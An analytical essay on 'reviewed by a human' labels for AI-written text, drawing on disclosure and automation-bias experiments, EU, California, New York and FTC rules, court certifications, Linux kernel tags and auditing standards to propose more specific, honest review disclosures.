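A second experiment used four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for an average of about $190,400. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested an average of $236,137 when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less with disclosure. When Sunita Sah later repeated the experiment, disclosure again made the advice more biased but had little or no effect on the estimators' guesses.

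The house experiment also included advisers who shared the estimator's interest in accuracy. Some had to disclose this in a note, which is closer to a review disclosure because it reassures the reader instead of warning them. Their suggestions averaged $204,640, compared with $204,331 from those who wrote no note, so the reassuring disclosure did not make the advice worse. But these advisers had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, while a reviewer with a long queue gains by checking less.

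### Why disclosure made the advice worse

Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel that the client has had fair warning. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect the client to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that many advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back, apparently because they thought obvious exaggeration would fail. Participants also judged misleading advice to be less unethical when it followed a disclosure. By contrast, Ismayilov and Potters found in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* that advisers did not consider deception more acceptable after a disclosure, and did not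 expect the disclosure to change their clients' behaviour much.

Strategic exaggeration is unlikely to occur with human-review labels, because a publisher who writes "reviewed by a doctor" expects readers to trust the text more and has no suspicion to compensate for. Licensing by fair warning doesn't fit a label that mentions only the review, because that label contains no warning. It fits better when the notice also says that AI wrote the text and may be wrong.

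### When disclosure improves conduct

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, examined what happens when advisers can refuse a conflict of interest, which the students in the coin experiment could not do. Advisees saw only nine of the 900 dots in a grid and had to estimate how many of the 900 were filled in. Advisers knew the answer and could earn $10 if the advisee's estimate was at least 100 too high.

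When advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest, those who had to disclose it gave advice that was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 for those who did not. In the next experiment, advisers could reject the conflict and instead earn $5 if the advisee was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict, but only 33% did so when they would have to disclose their choice. With disclosure, advice was 8 dots too high on average, compared with 62 without it, and 35% of advisees got the answer right, compared with 14%.

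In a third experiment, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest when there was no disclosure, 23% when disclosure was voluntary, and 16% when it was compulsory. Advisees in the voluntary group learned if their adviser had declined to disclose, which made declining look suspicious.

A publisher can likewise choose whether to have AI drafts reviewed. If it has to tell readers which articles nobody checked, it may arrange more reviews so that it has less to admit. But unlike the advisers, who could only disclose truthfully, a publisher can write "reviewed by an editor" after a ten-second glance, so a duty to disclose could produce more labels without more checking.

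Professional norms can also reverse the effect. Sah (2023) reports in *The paradox of disclosure* that disclosure reminds advisers of what their profession expects. It improved advice where the norm was to put clients first and made it worse where self-interest was normal. In her experiments with practising financial and medical advisers, disclosure typically reduced bias. This suggests that disclosure is more likely to help with doctors and editors, who have strong norms of putting others first, than with content farms.

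Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a paper on the side effects of disclosure, describes research on laws that make public what drug companies pay doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. The federal law hardly changed average payments, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

### Two other reasons to check less

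A reviewer who becomes careless after an announcement isn't necessarily showing moral licensing.

People may leave errors for the next person to catch. A writer who knows that an editor will review an AI draft has less reason to check it, and so does an editor who expects a second editor. This is true whether or not readers are told about the review. If an experiment compares drafts that were reviewed and labeled as reviewed with drafts that were neither, researchers could mistake the effect of expecting a review for an effect of the label.

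Producers and reviewers may also treat disclosure as a way to transfer responsibility to the reader. Sah points out that disclosure appeals to advisers partly because it may relieve them of responsibility, guilt or liability, on the principle of "buyer beware". A doctor who sends a message with the note "AI helped to write this, so please tell us if anything looks wrong" may feel that any remaining error is now partly the patient's responsibility. The doctor can feel this way without expecting the patient to find the error, unlike someone who leaves errors for a colleague to catch.

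The three explanations call for different remedies. If people leave errors for a colleague to catch, the organisation can tell each person what they missed, which kept people from loafing in Cymek's monitoring experiment. Such feedback would be less effective with a doctor who believes the patient has accepted the risk. In that case, the organisation could reword the notice so that it doesn't ask patients to do the checking.

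### Accountability and signed reviews

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's work to somebody, should have the opposite effect. But Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability makes people think harder only under fairly narrow conditions. People have to know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not be able to guess what their audience wants to hear. The audience has to be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and want to know how people reached their decision.

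A doctor's name at the end of a message to a patient meets few of these conditions. Most patients can't judge the medicine, and they rarely ask how the doctor checked the draft. A weekly review in which a senior colleague picks a few approved messages and asks the doctor to explain them would meet nearly all the conditions.

Accountability can also reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy showed less of this bias. In an earlier experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling professional pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

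Medical journals have tested directly whether naming reviewers improves their work. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, signing made no significant difference to how many planted weaknesses reviewers caught. Three other randomised trials measured the quality of the reviews instead of counting planted errors:

| Trial | What changed | Quality of reviews | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Rooyen and colleagues (1999), BMJ | Authors would learn the reviewer's name | No important difference | 35% of reviewers declined, compared with 23% |
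| Walsh and colleagues (2000), British Journal of Psychiatry | Reviewers signed their reports | Better when signed | Reviews were more courteous, took longer and recommended publication more often |
| van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), BMJ | Signed reviews might also appear online | No important difference | Reviewers took about 25 minutes longer |

Naming reviewers improved quality in one trial out of four. That trial included only people who had agreed to sign, about three quarters of those asked, so it provides little evidence about reviewers who would rather stay anonymous. In the last trial, both groups signed their reviews, so it tested the effect of wider publicity rather than of signing.

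These results don't fully apply to AI output. Some referees may be lenient with a paper because its authors will learn their names and could one day review their work. Someone who reviews a chatbot's draft has no author to offend, so signing the review might do more good there. But a paper's authors know the subject and will complain about a poor review, while most readers of a reviewed AI article never see the review and can't complain about it.

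### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person also affects who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her account, the human operator protects the technology's reputation, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

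An editor who has two minutes for each of 240 AI articles is in a similar position. The editor could have caught almost any single error, so each one looks like the editor's fault, but nobody could have caught them all in that time. Readers see the editor's name but not that of the manager who set the workload or chose the tool.

This can make the producer less careful even without moral licensing. If the reviewer absorbs the blame, the organisation has less reason to buy a better tool or allow more time, especially where the law also rewards it for having a human sign off. In the earlier example, the review leaves 13.4% of the drafts wrong. A tool that made half as many errors would reduce this to 6.7%. To match that with the old tool, the reviewer would have to catch about 67% of the errors instead of 33%. Disciplining the reviewer is unlikely to achieve this, because even training helped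 the BMJ's reviewers only slightly and briefly.

Reviewers who expect unfair blame may protect themselves by refusing the work. In the BMJ trial, more reviewers declined when authors would learn their names. Others could make needless edits to show that they have read the draft, which risks introducing errors into correct text. No study described here has measured either response among reviewers of AI output.

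### How to test for licensing

Researchers have applied licensing theory to AI disclosure, but not to human review. Klesel and Messer (2026) used the theory to study people who could choose an "eco-friendly" AI model, and found that those who chose it were less satisfied with the result. The idea that review disclosures license careless work remains a hypothesis, supported by analogy with a disputed effect.

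A direct test could ask reviewers to check two batches of AI drafts with planted errors. Everyone would review the first batch under the same conditions. Before the second, the experimenter would randomly assign reviewers to hear nothing or to receive one of three messages, each of which should affect them under only one of the explanations:

| Message before the second batch | Moral licensing | Leaving errors for others | Shifting responsibility to readers |
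|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the first batch saw your note about the AI and your review | Less careful | No change | No change |
| A colleague will check the second batch after you | No change | Less careful | No change |
| The publisher will tell readers of the second batch, who cannot look anything up, to verify the facts | No change | No change | Less careful |

The experimenter could tell a fifth group that an expert will ask them to explain some of their decisions, to test whether accountability makes them more careful. The experimenter would record the share of planted errors each reviewer caught, the sources they opened and the correct sentences they made wrong.

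The experiment would need about 165 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 standard deviations, and about 1,300 if the true effect is nearer 0.11. A hospital could run a simpler version by randomly switching off the default review line in the drafts its doctors see. It could plant errors in some of those drafts and stop any errors the doctors missed from reaching patients.

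## Laws that turn on a claim of human review

In the European Union and California, human review can remove the duty to tell people that AI wrote a text. Under American advertising rules and some court orders, people can face penalties for claiming a review that did not happen. A bill in New York would require labels on AI-written news, apparently even if an editor had reviewed it.

| Rule | What a review does | Who must review | Record of each review | Status in December 2026 |
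|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Removes the duty to label published AI text | Someone who knows the subject, or a responsible editor | None | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 3030 | Removes the duty to add an AI disclaimer to clinical messages | A licensed or certified health care provider | None specified | In force since 1 January 2025 |
| US endorsement guides | Supports an advertised claim of expert approval | An expert in the relevant field | None specified | Current version dates from 2023 |
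| Court certifications | Allows a lawyer to file AI-assisted text | Usually the lawyer | A signed statement | Vary from court to court |
| New York FAIR News Act | Apparently nothing, as the label stays | Reports conflict | Unclear | Passed in June 2026, apparently awaiting the governor's decision |

### Unlabelled AI text in the EU

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires organisations to disclose when they use AI to write or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

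The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the law firm Cooley reports came into force six days earlier, postponed some other parts of the AI Act but gave publishers no extra time. The only transparency duty it deferred was Article 50(2), which requires the makers of AI systems to mark their output, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator.

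In the version of the guidelines approved in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly. A newspaper's AI summary of a town council decision counts, and so does a lifestyle article about diets and disease. Private correspondence does not count as published, so the rule does not cover a doctor's message to a patient.

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its facts. Editorial control means that an editor who can approve, change or reject the text actually does so on substantive grounds. A publisher can't rely on merely having an editorial policy. Spell-checking, language editing, automated review and cursory approval, such as a glance or a bare signature, are not enough either, although people call them "review".

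The definition doesn't require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. If an expert checks the facts and misses two thirds of the errors, the text still counts as reviewed, and the publisher can leave off the label.

If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies. A newspaper that has AI shorten an approved article needs a person to review the shorter version too.

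The exception also covers only text. A realistic AI-made picture of a politician giving a speech needs a label even if an editor has approved it. Readers may therefore see an AI label on the picture but none on the reviewed AI article beside it, and conclude that a person wrote the article.

### What publishers have to document

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content sets out how organisations can show that they comply. The European Commission (2026) lists 266 signatories as of 18 November 2026, of which 219 signed the section for organisations that use AI to produce content. They include the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi, the airline Lufthansa and the European Court of Auditors.

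Media companies that already follow recognised editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories that want to use the exception must have a review policy that names whoever has editorial responsibility, gives their contact details, and describes the procedures and staff assigned to the reviews. Signatories may document the review of individual texts but do not have to.

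An authority that questions an article may therefore find a policy but no evidence that anyone opened the article's sources. The staffing description could still be revealing, for instance if it lists one editor for 240 AI articles a day.

The rule gives publishers a reason to review AI text, because AI labels tend to lower readers' trust. But a publisher that only pretends to review its articles avoids the label too. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the limit.

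Suppose a publisher with a turnover of €5 million produces 10,000 AI articles a year. An editor paid €30 an hour needs 20 minutes to check an article properly but only two to skim it, so skimming saves €9 an article, or €90,000 a year. The largest possible fine is €150,000. If the publisher cared only about money, the fine would deter it only if the chance of receiving the maximum was above 60% each year. A scandal like CNET's may be a stronger deterrent.

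### Clinical messages in California

California's AB 3030 requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when generative AI produced a written or spoken message to patients about their health, and to explain how to contact a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills. The California Legislature (2024) also exempted any communication "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The Medical Board of California (2024) lists this exemption among amendments made shortly before the law passed.

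California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*, and AI Law Wiki's *California AB 3030* lists it as in force. The Medical Board can discipline doctors who break it.

AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed" or require a record of the review. The EU guidelines require a check of the facts, but under AB 3030 a Californian doctor who reads a draft for ten seconds and sends it could plausibly claim the exemption. The reviewer can also be someone other than the patient's own doctor, including someone who is not a doctor.

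In both places, when someone is supposed to have reviewed AI output, people may see neither a sign of AI nor a review label. The risk is then that they assume a person wrote the text, rather than that a label reassures them too much. In the earlier example, 13.4% of reviewed drafts were still wrong. If messages that doctors write themselves were wrong 5% of the time, a patient who took a reviewed draft for the doctor's own writing would underestimate the risk of an error by 8.4 percentage points.

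The California exemption also lifts the requirement to tell patients how to contact a human. This matters little if the patient can reply to the doctor, but more if the message comes from an automated account.

An exempt message could still be safer than an unreviewed one with a disclaimer. In the same example, 20% of the unreviewed drafts were wrong. To match the review, the disclaimer would have to help patients catch a third of those errors, and few patients could. But the law could have required the disclaimer on reviewed messages too. If it helped patients catch even 5% of the remaining errors, the share of messages with uncaught errors would fall from 13.4% to 12.7%.

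However, a disclaimer could make patients distrust sound advice, and some might ignore a correct warning to go to hospital. Exempting reviewed messages also gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts. Neither argument rules out a notice that mentions both the AI and the review. UC San Diego Health was still adding such a notice in 2025, although its reviewed messages were exempt by then.

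### New York's bill on AI in news

New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). The bill would require news organisations to label content that is "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by AI, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. Under that wording, an editor's review would remove the need for a label only if the editor rewrote so much of the article that it was no longer substantially AI's work. An AI article that an editor had checked could therefore need a label in New York but not in the EU.

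It is less clear whether the bill also requires human review. The New York State Senate described an earlier version that required an employee with editorial control to review AI-created news before publication. Hoodline's *Albany Targets ‘Robot Reporters’ As New York Moves To Out AI* (2026) reports that the bill still included this requirement when it passed, but the Ethics and Journalism Initiative lists mandatory human oversight among the provisions of earlier versions. Cox (2026), in *New York Legislature Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated News*, gives the final bill numbers as S.8451-B and A.8962-B, so lawmakers amended the bill after the version the Senate described.

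Governor Kathy Hochul appears not to have decided yet whether to sign the bill. Unions representing journalists support it, and the president of the NewsGuild of New York called it a first step towards holding media companies accountable for their use of AI, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the bill unworkable and constitutionally suspect, and argues that it would burden the smallest outlets most.

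The lopsided votes don't guarantee that Hochul will sign the FAIR News Act. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that in November she vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that AI answers might be wrong, although it had passed almost unanimously. Hochul objected that the bill covered all generative AI regardless of context, including artistic work, and might violate free speech. The FAIR News Act is much narrower, but it regulates the press, which the US Constitution protects especially strongly.

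### "Reviewed by a doctor" in an advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies the American ban on deceptive business practices. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. A person's name or an organisation's seal can count as one. A doctor's approval on a website that sells a remedy could therefore be an endorsement, but the same words in a hospital's reply to a patient probably would not be. A false label that isn't an endorsement could still fall under the general ban on deception.

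Under section 255.3, an expert who endorses a product must have the expertise that the advertisement implies and must have used that expertise to evaluate the product. The expert must have examined the product at least as thoroughly as others in the field would need to before reaching the endorsement's conclusions.

A company might promote a heartburn remedy with 300 AI-written articles, each labelled "reviewed by a doctor". In an example from the guides, an advertisement in which "a doctor" endorses a hearing aid implies that the doctor knows about hearing. By the same reasoning, the articles' reviewer should know about digestive diseases. A dermatologist might be acceptable if the label made the limits of their expertise clear.

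The doctor would also have to examine each article closely enough to support its medical claims. In another of the FTC's examples, a doctor who has seen only customers' letters or a rodent study says that a drug safely lowers cholesterol. The endorsement is probably deceptive, and both the doctor and the advertiser are liable. A doctor who reads an AI article about the remedy without checking the studies behind it would be in a similar position. If the doctor read only 30 of the 300 articles, the company couldn't honestly put the label on the other 270.

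How much review the label requires depends on what readers take it to mean. The FTC judges advertisements by the overall impression they give, and many readers would probably take "reviewed" to mean that the doctor had found the medical advice sound, though the company could argue that it means only that a doctor read the article. Few companies would want to advertise a narrower claim, such as "A doctor checked the spelling of drug names," even though it would require much less work.

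Reviews can also go out of date. In the FTC's example of a builder who endorses a house paint, the manufacturer has to ask whether he still stands by his opinion before using it to advertise a new formula. The heartburn company would similarly have to go back to the doctor if AI rewrote the articles. Chatbots are a harder case because they write each answer after the customer asks. A doctor can test sample answers beforehand, but can't have reviewed the one the customer is reading.

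The company would have to disclose any link to the doctor that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect the doctor's credibility, such as the doctor owning shares in the company. It could also be liable when the doctor is not. In one example, a drug company shows a dermatologist a favourable study but withholds a larger one that found no benefit. The dermatologist has no reason to know the claim about the drug is false, so only the company is liable. A publisher that hid an AI tool's known errors from its medical reviewer might be liable in the same way.

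The guides don't require a log of each review. But advertisers need a reasonable basis for their claims, and the FTC tells them to instruct endorsers, monitor them and correct problems. A company that kept no record of what the doctor examined would struggle to defend the label.

### Lawyers who certify their checks

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after the lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by the citations when questioned. Several judges responded by requiring lawyers to certify that they had checked AI-assisted filings.

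Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft their filings or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation. Both are more informative than "reviewed by a lawyer" because Starr's wording specified the sources to check against and Baylson's specified what to check.

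A lawyer could comply with Baylson's order and still file a poor argument, because a real case can be irrelevant or contradict the point it is cited for. The federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed a broader certificate stating that a human had reviewed all AI-generated text, including the legal analysis, for accuracy. It dropped the proposal in 2024 and told lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings.

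Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have support and its factual claims have or are likely to have it. A separate AI certificate therefore adds little to the lawyer's duties. It may still remind a hurried lawyer to check the cited cases, and it makes it much less plausible for the lawyer to claim not to have known that ChatGPT invents citations.

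There is no good evidence on whether the certificates work. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who collects court decisions about AI-invented material, had recorded hundreds by the end of 2025. The problem therefore continued, but his count doesn't show whether it was less common in courts that required a certificate. A fair test would compare the share of filings with invented citations in similar courts with and without the requirement.

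Courts can enforce a claim of review more easily than patients or newspaper readers can. An opposing lawyer has a reason to look up the citations, a search can show within minutes that a case doesn't exist, and the judge can punish whoever signed. But if a certificate of review led the judge and the opposing lawyer to check less, it would weaken the enforcement that makes it credible.

### Green's objection to human oversight rules

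In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, while others call for officials to keep their discretion or for oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies assume people can reliably judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, and that research contradicts this assumption.

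If people can't review an algorithm's output effectively, requiring them to do so is harmful, because a government can adopt a flawed algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official then becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame in place of the agency and the company that sold the algorithm.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its formula secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. Requiring warnings doesn't show that judges can give such a score the right weight.

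Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before putting it to use. The public could also review the plan and reject it. A similar rule for Article 50(4) might require a publisher to test its editors on planted errors before it could leave labels off. Neither the EU nor California requires anything like this.

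Green's argument applies less directly to these laws than to the policies he studied. Reviewing a text before publication is different from deciding how long someone goes to prison, and a publisher can correct an article later. People are also better at some kinds of checking than others. A lawyer can reliably check whether a cited case exists, while doctors in a simulation missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages. Green's objection is therefore much stronger against AB 3030 than against a certificate that someone has looked up every citation.

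Defenders of oversight rules can reply that responsibility is useful even when reviewers miss many errors. A publisher that must answer for its AI articles has a reason to buy a better tool, publish fewer articles or correct mistakes quickly, none of which depends on an editor's ability to spot errors. Injured readers also know whom to complain to or sue. This works only if the responsible party controls the tool and the workload. The EU rule allows a company to hold editorial responsibility, which puts pressure on the party that can make these changes rather than on a single overworked editor.

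This reply justifies making someone answer for AI text, but not leaving off the label, since a publisher can take full responsibility for an article and still disclose that AI wrote it. The better defence is that the exemptions reward organisations for reviewing AI text. That works only if an authority can tell a careful review from a nominal one, and neither the EU nor California requires the records it would need to do so.

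## How to disclose a review honestly

Apart from some court orders, none of these laws specifies what a review disclosure should contain, so organisations have to decide for themselves. A sensible standard is that the disclosure should lead readers to rely on the output about as much as the review warrants, even if that lowers their trust.

### The right amount of trust

In the earlier example, 86.6% of the reviewed drafts are correct. An honest label should make readers less confident if they believe 95% are correct. But people in the experiments by Reis and colleagues gave a doctor's revision no measurable credit. If such readers think only 80% are correct, the same label should make them more confident.

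Trusting News surveyed 2,000 Americans about which disclosure wording they preferred, and recommends that journalists highlight human involvement, be specific and explain how AI benefits the audience. Its fill-in template offers "fact-checked" and "had a human check" as ways to describe the checking. These phrases can describe very different amounts of work, and the template has no space to say what nobody checked.

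The two goals are often compatible. Specific wording serves both, and Trusting News also tells newsrooms to disclose when nobody reviewed the content. The goals conflict when one label would lead readers to expect 95% of a publisher's articles to be correct and another would lead them to expect 84%. If 86.6% are actually correct, the second label is much more accurate, but a publisher that wants as much trust as possible would pick the first.

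### What to disclose

A useful disclosure gives people information about whatever determines the residual error rate, and about any errors they could catch themselves.

| Item | What it helps people judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's expertise | Whether the reviewer could recognise bad advice | "A pharmacist", not "our team" |
| Parts examined and parts skipped | Coverage | "The dosage table, but not the section on diet" |
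| Sources used | Whether the reviewer could catch a plausible false statement | "Compared with the manufacturer's leaflet" |
| Whether the reviewer saw the AI's answer first | How much the AI may have influenced the verdict | "She made her diagnosis before seeing the AI's" |
| Changes | Which text is new and may need a check of its own | "Rewrote the second paragraph" |
| Measured error rates | How many errors probably remain | "We found errors in 22 of 400 reviewed replies" |
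| What the reader should check | Which errors only the reader can catch | "Tell us about any other medicines you take" |

Nobody can list everything a reviewer didn't check, so an omission is worth disclosing only if readers would otherwise assume the reviewer had covered it and an error there could do harm.

A detection rate can mislead readers on its own. If 20% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, 6% of drafts are still wrong after review. If only 5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors, 3% are still wrong. Readers therefore need the residual error rate. The detection rate is more useful to the organisation and to later checkers, who can use it to re-estimate the residual error rate if a new AI tool makes similar errors more or less often.

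Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* (2026), a guide from a design consultancy, reproduces a notice from KXAN, an American television station. According to the notice, KXAN's journalists gathered all the facts, AI helped convert the article into its current format, and staff edited and approved it. This is much better than "reviewed by an editor" because readers learn where the facts came from and what the AI did. The notice leaves out whether anyone compared the converted article with the original, which is how an editor would catch a fact the AI had altered.

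### Rewriting "Reviewed by a doctor"

Suppose a patient who takes ramipril for high blood pressure asks her clinic whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. An AI tool drafts a reply saying a few days of ibuprofen should be fine. Dr Patel, a family doctor, reads the draft and opens the patient's medicines list and her last kidney test. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of people on ramipril, so he recommends paracetamol instead. He doesn't open her letters from the hospital.

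"Reviewed by a doctor" would be true, but the patient might assume that Dr Patel had read her whole record. The clinic could replace it with one line:

> AI drafted this reply. Dr Patel checked it against your medicines list and kidney test, but not your hospital letters, so please tell us if the hospital has changed your tablets.

A link could lead to a fuller version:

> Dr Patel, a family doctor, read the whole reply on 3 December. He saw the AI's draft before deciding what to advise. He used your medicines list and your kidney test from August. He did not open your hospital letters, and we have no record of medicines you buy without a prescription. The AI suggested ibuprofen, but Dr Patel recommended paracetamol instead. Nobody else has checked this change. This year we rechecked 400 replies that our doctors had reviewed. In 22 of them, or about 1 in 18, we found an error that could have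 affected the patient's care. Please contact us before taking paracetamol if you already take a cold or flu remedy, because many of these contain it too.

Each version ends with a request about something the patient knows and the doctor doesn't. A general request to "check this information carefully" would ask her to do the doctor's job.

The figure of 1 in 18 comes from a sample of 400, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 8%. Patients may find the figure alarming without a comparison, since messages that doctors write themselves contain errors too. The clinic should recheck a sample of those doctor-written messages in the same way and publish both figures.

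A pharmacist who checks the reply later needs more detail than the patient. The clinic could show the pharmacist the original draft with Dr Patel's changes marked, along with the results of its tests with planted errors. If the clinic's doctors caught 36 of 90 planted errors, the pharmacist would know a second search was worthwhile. But if the check is meant to be blind, the pharmacist should see all this only after writing down any objections.

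The software must not add the line about the medicines list by default, as UC San Diego's software did with its review line. It could instead log which parts of the record Dr Patel opened and ask him to confirm the wording before he sends the reply. The log still can't show how carefully he read those parts.

### Tags in the Linux kernel

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have tried to give a short review label an exact meaning. They attach tags to each patch, or proposed change, one of which is "Reviewed-by" followed by a name. Corbet (2007), in *RFC*, pointed out that the tag had begun to appear on patches before anyone had discussed what it meant. He drafted a "reviewer's statement of oversight" to define it.

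The definition of the "Reviewed-by" tag is now part of the Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* documentation. Anyone who adds the tag declares that they have done a technical review, have told the author about any problems, are satisfied with the author's response, and know of no issue that should keep the patch out. They don't guarantee that the patch works. Someone who has run the patch successfully can add a separate "Tested-by" tag.

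Developers can learn this much from the two words because they can look up the definition and often know the reviewer. According to the same guide, the tag helps a patch more when it comes from someone known for thorough reviews. Patients seldom know which doctors check carefully, so a clinic that used the tag would also have to explain it.

AI tools have made it less obvious who counts as a reviewer. In May 2026, Krzysztof Kozlowski proposed amending the guide to specify that a reviewer must be a person of known identity who has done the work. Kozlowski argued that tools cannot make statements or take responsibility for a review (quoted in Chehab, 2026).

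The Linux kernel's label for AI assistance was less successful. An earlier version of the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* required contributors who had used a language model to add the tag "Assisted-by: LLM". The tag originally included the model's name, but Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, objected that this gave companies free advertising and maintainers little useful information. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested listing what the AI had done instead, such as design, code or tests.

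Few people used the tag in any form. According to one message on the kernel's mailing list, the tag appeared on 706 changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that it appeared on about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it.

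If contributors used AI for half of the changes and tagged a fifth of those, 44% of the untagged changes would still involve AI, so a maintainer would learn almost nothing from a missing tag. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that kernel maintainers decided at a meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026 to drop the tagging requirement. They still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the covering letter instead of the permanent record, according to an article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026).

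The current version of the guide still requires an AI assistant that proposes a bug fix to say if it couldn't build or test the fix, or couldn't reproduce the bug. According to the guide, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. Such a note is more useful than a tag that only mentions AI, because maintainers learn what still needs checking.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, gave a similarly specific account of an AI-assisted patch that he posted in October. An AI tool wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the speed tests himself. Other developers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. Readers could tell from his account that a person had measured the patch's speed but had left much of the work on its correctness to the AI, though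 nobody has shown that this helped the developers find the bug.

### Auditors' two levels of assurance

Auditors use different wording for thorough and less thorough checks. Under the international standard for checking information other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions, they can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and state an opinion, for example that the emissions figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and conclude only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the figures are materially wrong. They must also warn readers that this assurance is substantially lower.

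Most reviews of AI drafts are closer to limited assurance, so "Dr Patel read this reply and noticed nothing wrong" is usually more accurate than the stronger claim "Dr Patel confirmed that this reply is correct".

Readers do not reliably distinguish the two levels of assurance, and experiments on this have had mixed results. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009) found that readers had more confidence in a sustainability report when it came with reasonable assurance from a large accounting firm, so the provider mattered as well as the level. The names can also mislead, because "reasonable" is the higher level but can sound like faint praise in everyday English.

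### eLife's fixed vocabulary

The scientific journal eLife has a similar problem with its names for levels. Its editors rate every paper they review with words from two fixed lists. According to Peer Community In's *Understanding the validity of standardised language in research evaluation*, the words for the importance of the findings are, from highest to lowest, "landmark", "fundamental", "important", "valuable" and "useful". The six words for the strength of the evidence range from "exceptional" to "inadequate".

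*Finding the right words to evaluate research* (Hardwicke et al., 2024) tested whether readers understand the order of the words eLife uses to rate studies. Each of 301 people with graduate degrees rated hypothetical studies from 0% to 100%, some described in eLife's words and others in plainer alternatives, such as "very strong" and "weak".

| | Importance in the intended order | Strength in the intended order |
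|---|---|---|
| eLife's words | 20% of participants | 15% of participants |
| Plainer words | 62% of participants | 67% of participants |

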